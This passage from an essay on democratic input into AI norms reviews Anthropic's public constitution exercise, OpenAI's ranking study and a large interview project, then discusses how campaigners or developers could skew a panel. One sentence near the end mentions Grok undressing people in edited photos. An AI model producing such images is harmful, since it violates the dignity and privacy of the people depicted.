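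Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles. About half of the ideas in it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic was already using, but the public's version emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability, and was about as good at language and mathematics. The two models had similar political leanings.

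The exercise had a much smaller effect on Anthropic's products. The two models were experiments, but in 2024 the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited the exercise. An outcry would probably not have produced this change, since no scandal had drawn attention to the subject.

The process had clear gaps. It included only Americans, although people all over the world use Claude. If the votes had been spread evenly, each statement would have received only about 34, which gives a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points. The organisers also kept only statements with broad support, so the list omitted some of the most divisive questions, which a model still has to handle.

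OpenAI tried a different design in *Collective alignment* (2025). It showed more than 1,000 people around the world several possible answers to the same prompt and asked them to rank the answers and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with what its Model Spec implied, and the two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted changes to the Spec and adopted some of them. Ranking actual answers is more concrete than voting on principles, since people who agree that a model should be "balanced" may disagree about which answer is balanced. But a sample of that size includes very few people from most countries, and OpenAI alone decided which disagreements justified a change.

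In a later and far larger exercise, *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Interviews can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a survey. However, the participants were users who chose to take part, so the exercise mostly missed people who avoid Claude or are harmed by other people's use of it. Anthropic also did not ask the participants to settle any particular norm.

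### Who can capture a panel

An invited panel would be harder for an outside campaign to enter than a comment thread, but a small panel can still be vulnerable. Suppose a Polis exercise has 1,000 participants, divided into groups of 900 and 100, and 90% of each group supports a statement. Multiplying the two rates gives the statement a score of 0.81. If 40 members of the smaller group, or 4% of the panel, are campaigners who vote against the statement, support in that group drops to 54% and the score to 0.49. The campaigners would have to vote like the rest of the group on other subjects, or the software might put them in a different group, but a patient campaign could do that. Organizers of an online panel also have to check that its members are people, because a language model can fill in a survey.

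The developer can control the result much more easily. It chooses the questions, approves the statements, rewords them as rules and decides which to adopt. Even in good faith, it could filter out whatever is inconvenient. Publishing the votes lets outsiders check the filtering, and explaining each rejected proposal makes self-serving choices easier to spot, though neither step obliges the developer to change its decision.

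Even a fairly run random panel could easily miss the people with the most at stake, such as those whom Grok undressed in edited photos. The developer can invite these people separately and ask them for evidence as well as votes. It then has to decide which groups count as affected, and organised groups will lobby hardest to be included.
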